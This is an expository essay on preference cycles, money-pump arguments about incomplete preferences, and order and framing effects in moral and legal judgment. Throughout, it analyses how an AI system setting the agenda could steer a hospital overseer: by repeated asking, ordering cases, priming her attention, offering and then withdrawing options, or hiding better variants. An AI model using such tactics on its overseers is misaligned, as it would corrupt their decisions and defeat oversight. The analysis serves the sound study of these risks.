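Psychologists have looked for cycles mostly in choices between gambles. These choices are very different from choosing a rule about telling patients bad news, but experimenters can pay out the winnings and repeat the questions many times.

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles, which Nurmi lists. The first paid $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24, and each later one paid 25 cents less with a chance 1 in 24 higher, down to $4.00 at 11 in 24. A sizable group of participants preferred the larger prize when comparing neighbours on the list, but the better odds when comparing the two ends. They seem to have ignored small differences in probability and attended to large ones, rather than counting criteria. A series of choices between neighbours could therefore lead them from the $4.00 gamble to the $5.00 one, which they would reject in a direct comparison.

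That result is still disputed. *Risky decision making testing for violations of transitivity* (2016) cites several later studies that did not replicate it, and reports that few of their participants behaved as the ignored-differences explanation predicts. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many people who predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity, the principle that if you usually pick A over B and B over C, you should pick A over C at least half the time. But the wavering student also violates this principle without ever holding a cyclic preference, so such violations can't settle the dispute.

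The strongest case for cycles comes from Butler and Pogrebna. They had 100 undergraduates choose between lotteries in pairs, for real money, and repeated every pair later. Their most productive set was this:

- X pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 with probability 1/3.
- Y pays £10 for certain.
- Z pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 with probability 2/3.

Someone who always chooses the lottery more likely to pay more can choose lottery X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Butler and Blavatskyy (2020) describe this in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* as the voting paradox within one person, with the possible outcomes taking the place of voters.

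About 59% of the answers to this set formed cycles. The rate ranged from 18% to 59% across the ten sets designed to produce cycles, and was 6% in a control set of more ordinary gambles. More consistent participants cycled more often than erratic ones, whereas one would expect the opposite if the cycles were mistakes.

In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) did not trust the statistical tests behind that conclusion, because they can go wrong when people differ in their preferences or when some questions cause more errors than others. His model assumes that each person has one fixed pattern of preferences but sometimes makes errors when answering. Everyone answered every question twice, so he could estimate how common errors were from how often the two answers differed. After allowing for errors, he found convincing cycles in three of the 11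 sets, held by an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of participants. The average over all the sets was 18%. *Testing Transitivity*, a later manuscript, counts four sets as statistically significant. Butler accepted the reanalysis as largely consistent with the original finding.

The two sides therefore agree that some people really do cycle when the options are well chosen. But most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction from the one the voting analogy predicts. In the set above, 26 people chose Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z on both occasions, while nobody showed the pattern predicted by counting both times. Birnbaum rejects counting as a description of how people choose in all 11 sets. Regret theory, in which people care about how much they might regret not choosing the other option, predicts cycles in the direction that most people showed.

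This matters mainly for predicting an overseer's preference cycles from a list of her values. A system that assumed people choose by counting how many of their values favor each option would have held back the wrong option for most of the people in this set whose preferences cycled. An agenda setter who can observe the direction of someone's cycle hardly needs to know how it arose, because any stable cycle can be exploited.

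Between the two rounds, participants also ranked all three lotteries side by side, which forces a consistent order. In the set above, the number of people showing the common cycle fell from 59 to 39 in the second round, but 18 people now cycled in the other direction, which no one had done in the first.

### Trading lives against lives

The best evidence against the idea that one person's conflicting values act like a committee concerns moral judgment. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) reports the judgments of 1,745 American adults about ways to end a war. Participants said what felt morally right in 21 scenarios with different numbers, in which sacrificing civilians would save a larger number of soldiers. In one scenario, six million soldiers were at risk, each civilian sacrificed would save two of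 them, and participants could sacrifice no civilians, or one, two or three million.

The researchers then checked each participant's choices for contradictions. If a participant's choice in one scenario implies that outcome A is more right than outcome B, none of their other choices should imply the reverse, either directly or through a chain of other outcomes. Economists call this requirement the generalized axiom of revealed preference, and a preference cycle would violate it. The test is demanding, because simulated participants who answered the 21 scenarios at random had a median of 61 violations, out of a possible 152.

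In the main version of the dilemma, 71% of participants had no violations. Some of them could pass easily by following a simple rule, such as always sparing every civilian. But among those who at least sometimes chose a compromise, sacrificing some civilians to save some soldiers, 59% also had no violations. That is hard to explain unless they were trading one kind of life against the other at fairly steady rates, as an overseer who scores the prognosis rules would.

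The psychologist Joshua Greene objected to the conclusions that Guzmán and colleagues drew about his theory, in which emotional reactions compete with deliberate reasoning. He argued that the theory allows people to compromise. In *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), the same team answered that the theory may allow compromises but can't explain why they are so consistent with each other. The two sides disagree about the mental process behind the compromises, not about their consistency.

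For the hospital's overseer, the study has the same limitation as the ticket experiment. It set only two values against each other, and counting how many values favor each option can't produce a cycle with two. Both values were also numbers of lives, which are far easier to trade off than honesty and kindness. So the study shows that many people can weigh conflicting moral values consistently, but not that they would do so with three values arranged to produce a cycle.

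It also found that the steady rates were temporary. Every participant judged the 21 scenarios twice, each time with a different account of who had consented to the war. On a scale where 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally, the average weight on civilians was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Seventy-eight percent of participants gave different judgments under their two accounts, and most of these people still did not contradict themselves within either account.

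This is not a framing effect, because the facts about consent had changed and it is reasonable to respond to them. But Guzmán and colleagues infer that people form their weights when they face a dilemma and keep them while the situation stays the same. If so, an overseer could start with no settled view of how to weigh honesty against kindness and still choose consistently between every pair of rules. The AI system would gain nothing by reordering the pairs, but it might gain a lot from what she read before the first one.

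## Choosing in sequence when some options cannot be ranked

An agenda setter can manipulate someone whose preferences are incomplete, even if they contain no cycle. A person who cannot rank two options may reasonably choose either, and a series of such choices can lead her from one option to another that she would never have switched to directly.

Suppose the hospital's overseer starts with rule A, under which patients are told everything at once and their families get a written summary. Rule A− is the same but without the summary, and she considers it slightly worse. Under rule B, patients are told gradually. She can't rank B against A or A−.

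The AI system asks whether she wants to replace A with B. She does not consider B worse than A, so she may agree. Later it asks whether she wants to replace B with A−. She does not consider A− worse than B, so she may agree again. She has now approved A−, which she considers worse than A, although she never swapped a rule for one she considered worse.

This is a *money pump*, a sequence of choices, each allowed by someone's preferences, that leaves them with less than they could have kept for free. The best-known money pumps use cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a dean who charges a new professor $20 a time to swap between three contracts, until the professor has the first contract again and is $60 poorer. The sequence from A to B to A− works without a cycle, but only because A and B are unranked rather than tied. If they were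 tied, she would prefer B to A− and refuse the second swap.

### Gustafsson's argument for complete preferences

Gustafsson uses such sequences to argue that rational preferences must be complete. He starts from the premise that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. For the chooser to pay knowingly, she must know every offer in advance, since otherwise her loss might only show that the exploiter knew more than she did.

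The two swaps above are not enough for his purpose, because the overseer could have stopped at B. So he asks where an overseer who made both swaps went wrong. He argues that the mistake was to give up A for a choice between B and A−, and not to make the second swap, because by then A was no longer available and A− was no worse than B. He also holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person does afterwards, so he concludes that giving up A was a mistake even if the overseer would have stayed at B.

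This gives him a rule of caution, under which an overseer doesn't give up an option for a later choice between a worse version of it and something she doesn't prefer to it. An overseer who follows this rule never gives up A in the first sequence. But Gustafsson builds a second money pump that works because the overseer is cautious. She starts with A and knows that she will receive up to four offers. B− is slightly worse than B, and A−− is slightly worse than A−. She can't rank any version of A against any version of B.

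| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | She gets A− | She receives offer 2 |
| 2 | She gets A−− | She receives offer 3 |
| 3 | She gets B | She receives offer 4 |
| 4 | She gets B− | She keeps A |

She reasons backward from the last offer. At offer 4 she might choose either A or B−. If she refuses offer 3, she could therefore end up with B−, which is worse than B, or with A, which is not better than B. Being cautious, she would accept B. Offer 2 is then a choice between A−− and B, and she might choose either. If she refuses offer 1, she could therefore end up with A−−, which is worse than A−, or with B, which is not better than A−. So she cautiously accepts A− immediately, although she could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

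Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. On his account, an overseer may have complete preferences even if she hasn't yet compared rules A and B. Her preferences are incomplete if she compares the two carefully and still cannot rank them.

### Refusing anything worse than what one has turned down

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that nothing in the overseer's preferences forces her into a loss. She can avoid one by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. In the first sequence, she gave up A, so she refuses A− and stays at B.

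The policy also protects her against the four offers. If she has refused B at offer 3, she won't accept B− at offer 4, so refusing B leaves her with A. If she has refused A− at offer 1, she won't accept A−− at offer 2. She can therefore refuse the first offer knowing that she will end up with A or B, neither of which is worse than A−.

Thornley proves that a policy like this never makes her act against her own preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose the policy excluded one option because it was worse than something she had turned down, and she liked the only remaining option even less. Then both would be worse than what she had turned down. She would have foreseen this and avoided that position.

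Looking ahead is not enough to protect her. If she could end up choosing between B and A−, she cannot predict from her preferences which she will pick. She also needs either a plan or a memory of what she has refused.

Gustafsson replied to Thornley that the overseer has no reason to reject A− at the second swap, because A is no longer available and its loss should not concern her any more than other sunk costs. In his book, he makes a similar objection to sticking to a plan. The mildest requirement he considers is to follow your plan unless you prefer to deviate from it. He concedes that this would block the four-offer money pump, but he doubts that rationality requires it, because someone who doesn't prefer the plan to the alternative seems free to choose either.

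This objection matters more to a theory of rationality than to the overseer. She can adopt Thornley's policy even if rationality does not require it, and under his assumptions she never has to take an option she likes less than another available one. If she is free to choose either B or A−, her memory of A can be her reason for choosing B.

Philosophers still disagree about whether rationality requires complete preferences. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that it does not. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, argue that small-improvement arguments such as Chang's need not reveal any problem for rational choice. On the other side, Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, cite a newer money-pump argument for completeness by Gustafsson,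 though they acknowledge many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability. They also list a theory of Levi's among those with incomplete preferences.

The dispute also affects the case for requiring transitive preferences. Someone torn between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer might have no ranking of the two, or it might be indeterminate which ranking she has. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money-pump argument for transitive preferences fails if rational preferences can be incomplete, but works if they can only be indeterminate.

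### Committing to a plan

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalised this kind of defence as a rule and proved what it achieves. At each point, the chooser sets aside any plan still open to her that is worse than another open plan. She may then pick any remaining plan unless it is worse than one she could have followed earlier.

Petersen distinguishes two levels of protection. A chooser is *unexploitable* if her preferences never require her to accept a sure loss. She is *opportunistic* if she never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when her preferences allow it. An overseer who accepts anything no worse than what she has is not opportunistic, because she may go from A to B to A−. An overseer who follows Petersen's rule is both unexploitable and opportunistic, whether she picks the best plan afresh at each step, predicts her own later choices, or fixes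 a plan at the start and sticks to it.

The rule does not determine which of the acceptable plans she should follow. Petersen gives the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. The mule is free to go either way, but once it starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up. Petersen sees no problem in this, and there may be none for the mule, but a farmer who wanted it to drink might still try to influence its first step.

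Thornley and Petersen wrote about artificial agents, partly because incomplete preferences might help designers build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Such an agent could keep a perfect record of the options it had turned down. A person who answers an AI system's questions all afternoon would probably need to keep a written list of rejected options.

### Wentworth and Lorell's reply

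An overseer might try to avoid the problem by never swapping between options she cannot rank. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, show the disadvantage of this policy with an example in which they share a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They receive random offers to change the topping, and either can veto a change.

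John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both would like the result. An overseer who refused any switch that was worse by her standard of either honesty or kindness would have the same problem. If she started with A− and the system offered B, then A, she would refuse B and never reach A.

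Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. If one kind of offer is more common, they can draw lots to decide which vetoes to drop, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. But the contract also gives them a complete ranking of pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that anyone with incomplete preferences of this kind has an incentive to complete them.

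Thornley answered that a different rule would work just as well. The overseer should avoid any sequence of swaps if another available sequence is at least as good on every value and better on one. She can choose freely among the rest. If she has A− and knows that accepting B will lead to an offer of A, then under this rule she should not stay at A−, even though she still has no ranking of A and B.

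Wentworth replied that people don't usually know which offers will come. When someone offers him and Lorell anchovy for their mushroom, they can't tell whether they will later have a chance to swap it for pepperoni. Thornley proposed in response to treat the possible offers as a gamble. If there is a 50% chance that accepting B will lead to an offer of an improved A, the overseer can compare A with that gamble.

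He also pointed out that committing in advance does not always help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that only people who choose B will be able to get an improved A, and a 50% chance that only people who choose A will be able to get an improved B. If she chooses A with probability p, she misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 50% whatever p is. A commitment reduces this risk only if one kind of opportunity is more likely than the other.

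Wentworth's point about unknown offers is the more serious one for the hospital's overseer, because the AI system decides what to ask next and may not tell her. Thornley's proof that his policy never conflicts with her preferences assumes that she knows what offers are coming. If she had committed to a ranking and the system knew it, the system could also choose its later offers with that ranking in mind.

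### Leading her from A to B

All these defences protect the overseer from ending up with A− when she could have had A, but none stops her from being led to swap A for B. A setter *exploits* her if it leaves her with something worse than she could have kept, and *steers* her if it gets her to choose the option it prefers from among those she may choose. If the system wants B, it can steer her with the first swap alone.

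Gustafsson considers the first sequence a poor way to exploit someone, because she might stop at B, and the exploiter would then only have traded one thing for another. He adds that this trade need not be against her interest. But a setter that wants B approved would be satisfied if she stopped at B.

She can refuse B, so the system's simplest way to make her acceptance more likely is to keep asking until she accepts. If she has no reason to favour either rule and in effect flips a coin each time, the probability that she accepts B at least once in five attempts is 97%. Thornley's policy allows her to accept, because B is not worse than anything she has turned down. An overseer who always repeated her first answer would be safe from this tactic, but her preferences don't require her to do that.

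Gustafsson's rule of caution makes her position worse. The system can secure B with just the last two of his four offers, by telling her that she can have B now or choose between A and B− later. A cautious overseer must take B, even though she doesn't prefer it to A. By swapping the roles of A and B, the system could make her take A instead. Thornley's policy does help here, since it lets her refuse B safely and keep A.

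But his policy can also work in the system's favour. Suppose the system first gets her to replace A with B, and the family summary later becomes unavailable, so that the only alternative to B is A−. She could choose either if she had never seen A, but because she turned A down, the policy requires her to keep B. To steer her to B, the system could therefore first offer an especially good version of the rival rule, get her to give it up, and then offer only the ordinary version.

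Petersen examines this effect when options appear that the chooser had not foreseen, and proves that it has a limit. Suppose she can rank options within a group, such as versions of A or versions of B, but not across groups. Then her past refusals never settle the choice between the best options in each group. This helps if the aim is to keep her preferences incomplete, but it also leaves open the choice that an agenda setter would most like to influence.

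### A compromise that no weighting supports

So far, the system has led her to a rule that she could also have chosen with every option in view. Grouping can also lead her to one that she should have rejected. Suppose she gives each rule points for honesty and kindness, and that a third rule, C, tells patients their diagnosis immediately but leaves the outlook for a later visit. If w is the weight on honesty, between 0 and 1, and kindness gets the rest, the totals are:

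| Rule | Honesty | Kindness | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Because her conflict is unresolved, we assume she has not ruled out any value of w. C beats A if w is below 0.4, and it beats B if w is above 0.6. No value of w meets both conditions, so C is never the best of the three. When she chooses among all three rules, A and B are admissible by Levi's test, but C is not.

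Now suppose the system presents two rules at a time. It first offers A and C, and she picks C, which is admissible because w might be below 0.4. It then offers C and B, and she keeps C, which is admissible because w might be above 0.6. Each choice passed Levi's test, but she has approved a rule that is not the best of the three under any single weighting.

Thornley's policy does not exclude C, because C is not worse than A or B. A is less kind than C, and B is less honest. Petersen's rule does not exclude C either, because it removes an option only if another is better, and neither A nor B is better than C under every weighting.

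Levi discusses a case with the same structure. George wants to stay the course in the Iraq War and Tony wants to cut and run, while both rank a phased withdrawal in the middle. Suppose each man's favourite scores 1 and his least favourite 0. The phased withdrawal can come out best under some average of their two views if both men score it at 0.5 or higher, but not if both score it below 0.5, in which case Levi calls it "second worst". C is second worst in this sense because it scores the equivalent of 0.4 on each value. If it scored 6 points on each instead of 4, it would be the best rule for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

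Levi accepts that his test can forbid the phased withdrawal (C) when all three options are available, yet permit it against either A or B alone. He rejects a weaker standard, *maximality*, which permits any option unless another one beats it under every weighting the chooser has not ruled out. Maximality would permit C even among all three. Levi's test excludes C only if the chooser sees A and B together, and the agenda setter decides whether she does.

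How often she would end up with C after two questions depends on how she wavers. If she keeps the same weight for both questions, she never ends up with C. If a new weight between 0 and 1 comes to mind at random for each question, she picks C over A 40% of the time and C over B 40% of the time, so she ends up with C 16% of the time. A system could probably raise that figure by drawing her attention to kindness before the first question and to honesty before the second.

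She could avoid ending up with C by treating each answer as a commitment. If she picks C over A, she rules out every weight above 0.4, so she must then prefer B to C. But this gives a system a new way to steer her toward B. Suppose she flips a coin whenever her remaining weights allow either answer. Asked directly about A and B, she picks B half the time. If the system asks about A and C first, half the time she picks C and must then choose B. The other half, she picks A and then flips a coin between A and B. Asking about rule C first therefore raises the chance that she ends up with B from 50% to 75%, even though C could never have won.

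### What she loses

Even by her present values, ending up with C is worse than flipping a coin between A and B. The coin flip would have given her an expected score of 5 on honesty and 5 on kindness, compared with 4 and 4 for C. This average matters if she faces many such decisions, though it may seem irrelevant to a single one. Over 100 decisions, choosing C every time gives her 400 points on each value, while choosing A and B 50 times each gives her 500 on each.

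It is harder to say what she loses when the system steers her from A to B, because her present values do not rank A above B. (Whether the system has wronged her anyway is a separate question, discussed later.) But if she later decides that honesty deserves a weight of 0.7, A will be worth 7 points to her and B only 3. She could have made the same mistake by flipping a coin, but a coin would have favoured each rule equally, while the system always favours B.

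That difference grows with repetition. If the system steers her to B in all 100 decisions, she gets 1,000 points for kindness and none for honesty. Coin flips would have given her about 500 of each. Neither total is better under every weighting, so she has not suffered a sure loss. But the first total is better only if honesty has less than half the weight. The hospital would therefore act on a view about honesty and kindness that its overseer never adopted.

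She may also end up with a worse option than she could have had, without noticing. Small differences do not settle her choice between A and B, so she might accept B− in place of A as readily as she would accept B. Suppose gradual telling works better with a follow-up call, but the calls are expensive and the system is trying to save money. It could draft B−, which leaves out the call, and never mention B. The rules in this section compare only options she has seen, so she could follow all of them and still not learn that a better version was possible.

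## Experiments on the order and wording of moral questions

Money pumps work on someone whose preferences stay the same from one question to the next, but in experiments on moral judgment, the questions often seem to change what people think. An *order effect* occurs when people's judgment of a case depends on which case they judged before it. A *framing effect* occurs when their judgment depends on how the same facts are worded. If the hospital's overseer is subject to either effect, an AI system could steer her with a much simpler agenda than a money pump.

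### Pushing a hiker and throwing a switch

Many of these experiments use versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can save the five by diverting the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it, which kills the hiker. Most people disapprove of pushing the hiker, but many see nothing wrong with diverting the boxcar.

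In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers, who know these cases well, would judge them the same way in either order. They compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all three groups. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (2011) reports that 54% of the philosophers rated the two trolley acts as equally good or bad when Switch came first, compared with 73% when Push came first. Among those with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%. Results were similar for other familiar pairs, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer him one.

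The pair then tried to make the effect shrink in a larger study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. Half of them got Push as the other case, and the rest got Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path.

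Participants gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. The average ratings show which judgments moved:

| Case | Rating when judged first | Rating when judged second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Order affected judgments of Switch the most. On average, people who judged it first thought throwing the switch was slightly good, while people who had just judged Push or Drop thought it was very slightly bad. Researchers call cases like Switch *labile*, because judgments of them shift with order, and cases like Push *stable*. The difference is one of degree, since judgments of Push and Drop also shifted by more than chance would explain.

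An agenda setter could push the overseer's judgment of a labile case in either direction. A system that wanted her to approve something like throwing the switch would ask about it first. If the system wanted her to reject the idea, it would first ask about something most people condemn.

### People who say their views are settled

The philosophers in the 2015 study were about as sensitive to order as the other participants. Their order effects were slightly smaller, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Specialists in ethics did no better than other philosophers. The specialists rated the two cases alike 26% of the time when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% for the other philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against reading much into the specialists' larger shift, because they made many such comparisons and the groups were small.

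The experiment also tested the effect of thinking harder. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and could not answer until 15 seconds after reading the case. They took about twice as long as the other participants, typically 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49. Fewer of them rated the cases alike (39% instead of 54%), so reflection affected their answers, but it did not make the answers depend any less on order. However, a minute and a half is much shorter than the days an overseer might spend on a hospital rule.

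The most relevant result for this topic is that the order effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they had already made up their minds. The philosopher Regina Rini had suggested that some participants in the first study might never have formed a settled view of the cases. So in 2015 the researchers asked participants whether they had, and 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the related moral principle before the experiment.

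This result is only weak evidence against the idea that unresolved value conflict makes people easy to steer. Rini objected that professionals may be reluctant to describe their own opinions as unstable, especially when nobody has told them that it is acceptable to do so. Participants were also asked about stability after they had given their answers. And someone can have a stable opinion about a famous puzzle without having settled how to weigh saving lives against not killing. Most studies of order or wording don't measure whether a participant's values conflict, so they can't show whether resolving the conflict would have protected anyone from these effects.

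### Effects on general principles

If the order of cases changed the principles that people endorse, it could also affect decisions that were never on the agenda. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether order has this effect on endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine would explain why pushing the hiker is worse than throwing the switch.

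In the first study, participants answered a question about the doctrine after judging all the cases. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, worked in the same direction, the gap widened to 70% under one arrangement and 28% under the other. Schwitzgebel suggests that some philosophers let the order decide their judgments of the cases and then picked a principle to justify them.

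The 2015 study did not replicate this. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine 59% of the time when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that only 66 of their philosophers were unfamiliar with the earlier research and took a version of the test close to the original. Of these, 22 of 40 endorsed the doctrine under one order and 14 of 26 under the other. These rates are nearly equal, but the group was too small to rule out an effect as large as the first one. The 2015 study also left out the moral luck cases, which had seemed to strengthen the effect. Whether order can change a philosopher's principles is therefore unresolved, and the earlier figures of 70% and 28% should not be taken as typical.

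The choice of cases did affect philosophers' answers in 2015. Among those who had judged Drop, 32% said that harming one person to help several was morally better if done face to face than in a less personal way, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push, which involves physical contact. An AI system that selects the examples an overseer considers before writing a policy might influence the policy in the same way, whatever order the examples appear in.

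The failed replication also matters for a dispute about whether order effects are errors. Someone who judges Switch after Push may have learned something from considering Push first. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (Horne and Livengood, 2017) distinguishes such "updating" from genuine order effects, which an experimenter can measure only after every participant has seen all the cases. The result that failed to replicate, on the question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, met that standard, unlike the ratings of the individual cases.

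Horne and Livengood add that order can be evidence. For example, a smile followed by a frown tells you something different from the reverse. They argue that if sensitivity to order were enough to discredit a judgment, it would also discredit memory, testimony and perception. Their argument seems less convincing for philosophers judging the trolley problem, since 77% of those in the 2015 study already knew the problem and probably learned little from a second version. But a hospital overseer who has never compared two prognosis rules may well learn from the first one. She could then be responding reasonably to each case, even though the system determined what she learned first.

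### Organ donors and shipwrecked sailors

The trolley problem is very different from anything an overseer would be asked to approve. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) comes closer, because its participants ruled on requests and criminal charges. Its five experiments, with 1,023 participants in all, nearly all of them laypeople, paired legal cases that most people would accept with cases that most would reject.

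In the first experiment, a hospital patient wants to end his life on the premises so that his organs can save two other people. He and the hospital ask a court whether this would be lawful. In one version he has multiple sclerosis, and in the other he has long-term depression. Participants took the role of the judge and decided both requests, one after the other:

| Patient's condition | Granted when judged first | Granted when judged second |
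| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple sclerosis | 61 of 98 (62%) | 39 of 101 (39%) |
| Depression | 21 of 101 (21%) | 9 of 98 (9%) |

People were more likely to grant each request when it came first. Changing the order reversed the majority's decision on the patient with multiple sclerosis. Troop and Lagnado describe the depression case as stable because its average acceptability fell only from 33 to 27 on a scale of 100, which could be due to chance. But the share of people who granted that request fell by more than half, a statistically significant drop.

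The second experiment was based on an English murder trial of 1884. In its scenario, three sailors are starving on a lifeboat, and two survive by killing and eating the third. In the "captain" version, the crew draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. In the "apprentice" version, the captain and the mate secretly decide to kill the apprentice and do so while he sleeps. Participants acted as jurors and rated how reasonable it was for the survivors to argue that their circumstances had forced them to kill.

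This time, order mainly affected ratings of the less acceptable case. The apprentice version scored 51.5 out of 100 when people judged it first, but 36.2 when they had just judged the captain version. Ratings of the captain version barely changed with order. Judgments of the apprentice version moved away from the preceding judgment, whereas judgments of multiple sclerosis and of throwing the switch had moved towards it.

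The third experiment confirmed this with new participants. When people judged only the apprentice version, 72 of 102 (71%) convicted the sailors, compared with 90 of 98 (92%) when they judged the captain version first.

An agenda setter cannot rely on a rule such as "put the harsh case first to make the next one look bad". That would have worked in the hospital experiment, but in the shipwreck experiment the milder case made the harsher one look worse. The agenda setter would have to find out how order affects judgments of each particular pair, perhaps by trying both orders on many people. An AI system that deals with many overseers might be able to do that.

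People steered by the order of the cases might not notice. In the second experiment, 61% of participants said that the first case had not affected their judgment of the second.

### Why some judgments move and others do not

One explanation is that people want to be consistent, or at least to look consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may feel that approving of flipping the switch would be hard to defend, since both acts sacrifice one person to save five.

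That alone does not explain why the effect runs mostly one way. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel noticed this asymmetry in earlier experiments they reviewed for *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (2011). In one, 94% of people accepted throwing the switch when they judged it first, and 78% did when they had first judged a case like Push. Acceptance of pushing was 46% in one order and 48% in the other. According to them, order affects only actions that people normally accept, and only when they follow an action that people reject. Their own experiment largely confirmed this pattern.

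They suggest that people transfer a negative judgment to the next case if the two seem similar enough in morally relevant ways. They therefore predicted a stronger effect if several intermediate cases, each slightly different from the last, came between Push and Switch. A system trying to get the overseer to reject a rule could try starting with one she finds clearly unacceptable and approaching its real target in small steps.

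Troop and Lagnado consider whether some cases are so clear that people have little room to change their answers. This could explain why the asymmetry appears even if people want to be consistent. But the shipwreck results remain a problem, because a wish to be consistent should have made people more lenient towards the apprentice's killers after they had excused the captain's killers, and instead people became harsher.

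Another explanation is *salience*, meaning that one case draws attention to something people would otherwise overlook in the other. The captain version might make people realise that the crew could have drawn lots, which would make the apprentice's death look less excusable. Salience can move judgments of one case in either direction without affecting judgments of the other.

The psychologists Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed a more specific version in 2014. In their account, people understand a dilemma through a causal model, a mental map of what leads to what, and an earlier case can change which part of it they attend to. In Switch, separate paths lead from the switch to the five survivors and to the one death. People who see Switch first attend mainly to the survivors. Push makes the path from the act to the victim's death hard to ignore, and people who then see Switch notice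 a similar path there. Switch doesn't affect Push in the same way, because Push has no separate path to the survivors, who live only because the boxcar hits the hiker.

This explains the asymmetry in the trolley cases well, but it does not obviously explain the shipwreck results, since the survivors in both versions live by killing and eating someone, and only the way they choose the victim differs.

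Troop and Lagnado tested the salience explanation directly. If the captain version works by making people think of drawing lots, telling them about that option should have a similar effect. In the third experiment, some jurors read a speech in which the prosecutor pointed out that the sailors could have drawn lots. Of the jurors who read it, 75% convicted, compared with 71% of those who judged the apprentice version without the speech and 92% of those who judged the captain version first.

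The fifth experiment used a more vivid speech, about the whaling ship *Essex*, whose starving survivors did draw lots. Of the people who read it, 37% later mentioned a fairer way to choose the victim, compared with 9% of those who didn't, so at least some had taken in the information. But the conviction rate was 68% with the story and 63% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, students instead discussed the case in groups, in the hope that someone would think of a lottery. Their individual conviction rate afterwards was 72%, the same as for students who worked alone.

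Troop and Lagnado suggest that using information to make a decision may affect people more than reading it does. Nobody has confirmed this. If deciding a preliminary case does influence people more than reading the same point in a speech, an overseer checking an AI system's arguments for bias would have to look at the questions it asks as well as the statements it makes.

### Lives saved and lives lost

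The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment on wording in 1981. Schwitzgebel and Cushman included a version of it in their 2015 study, in which a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. Some participants read that Programme A saves 200 of them for certain, while Programme B has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 600 people die under Programme A.

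The wording made a large difference. On the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when they read how many people would die, but only 32% did when they read how many would be saved. For the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%. The 62% of philosophers who said they already knew about such framing effects were no less affected. Instructions to reflect, which told people to consider different ways of describing the case, did not reduce the effect either.

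The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may have a good reason to answer differently under the two wordings. They might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. The certain programme would then be better than it sounds under the first wording and worse than it sounds under the second, so it would make sense to choose it only under the first.

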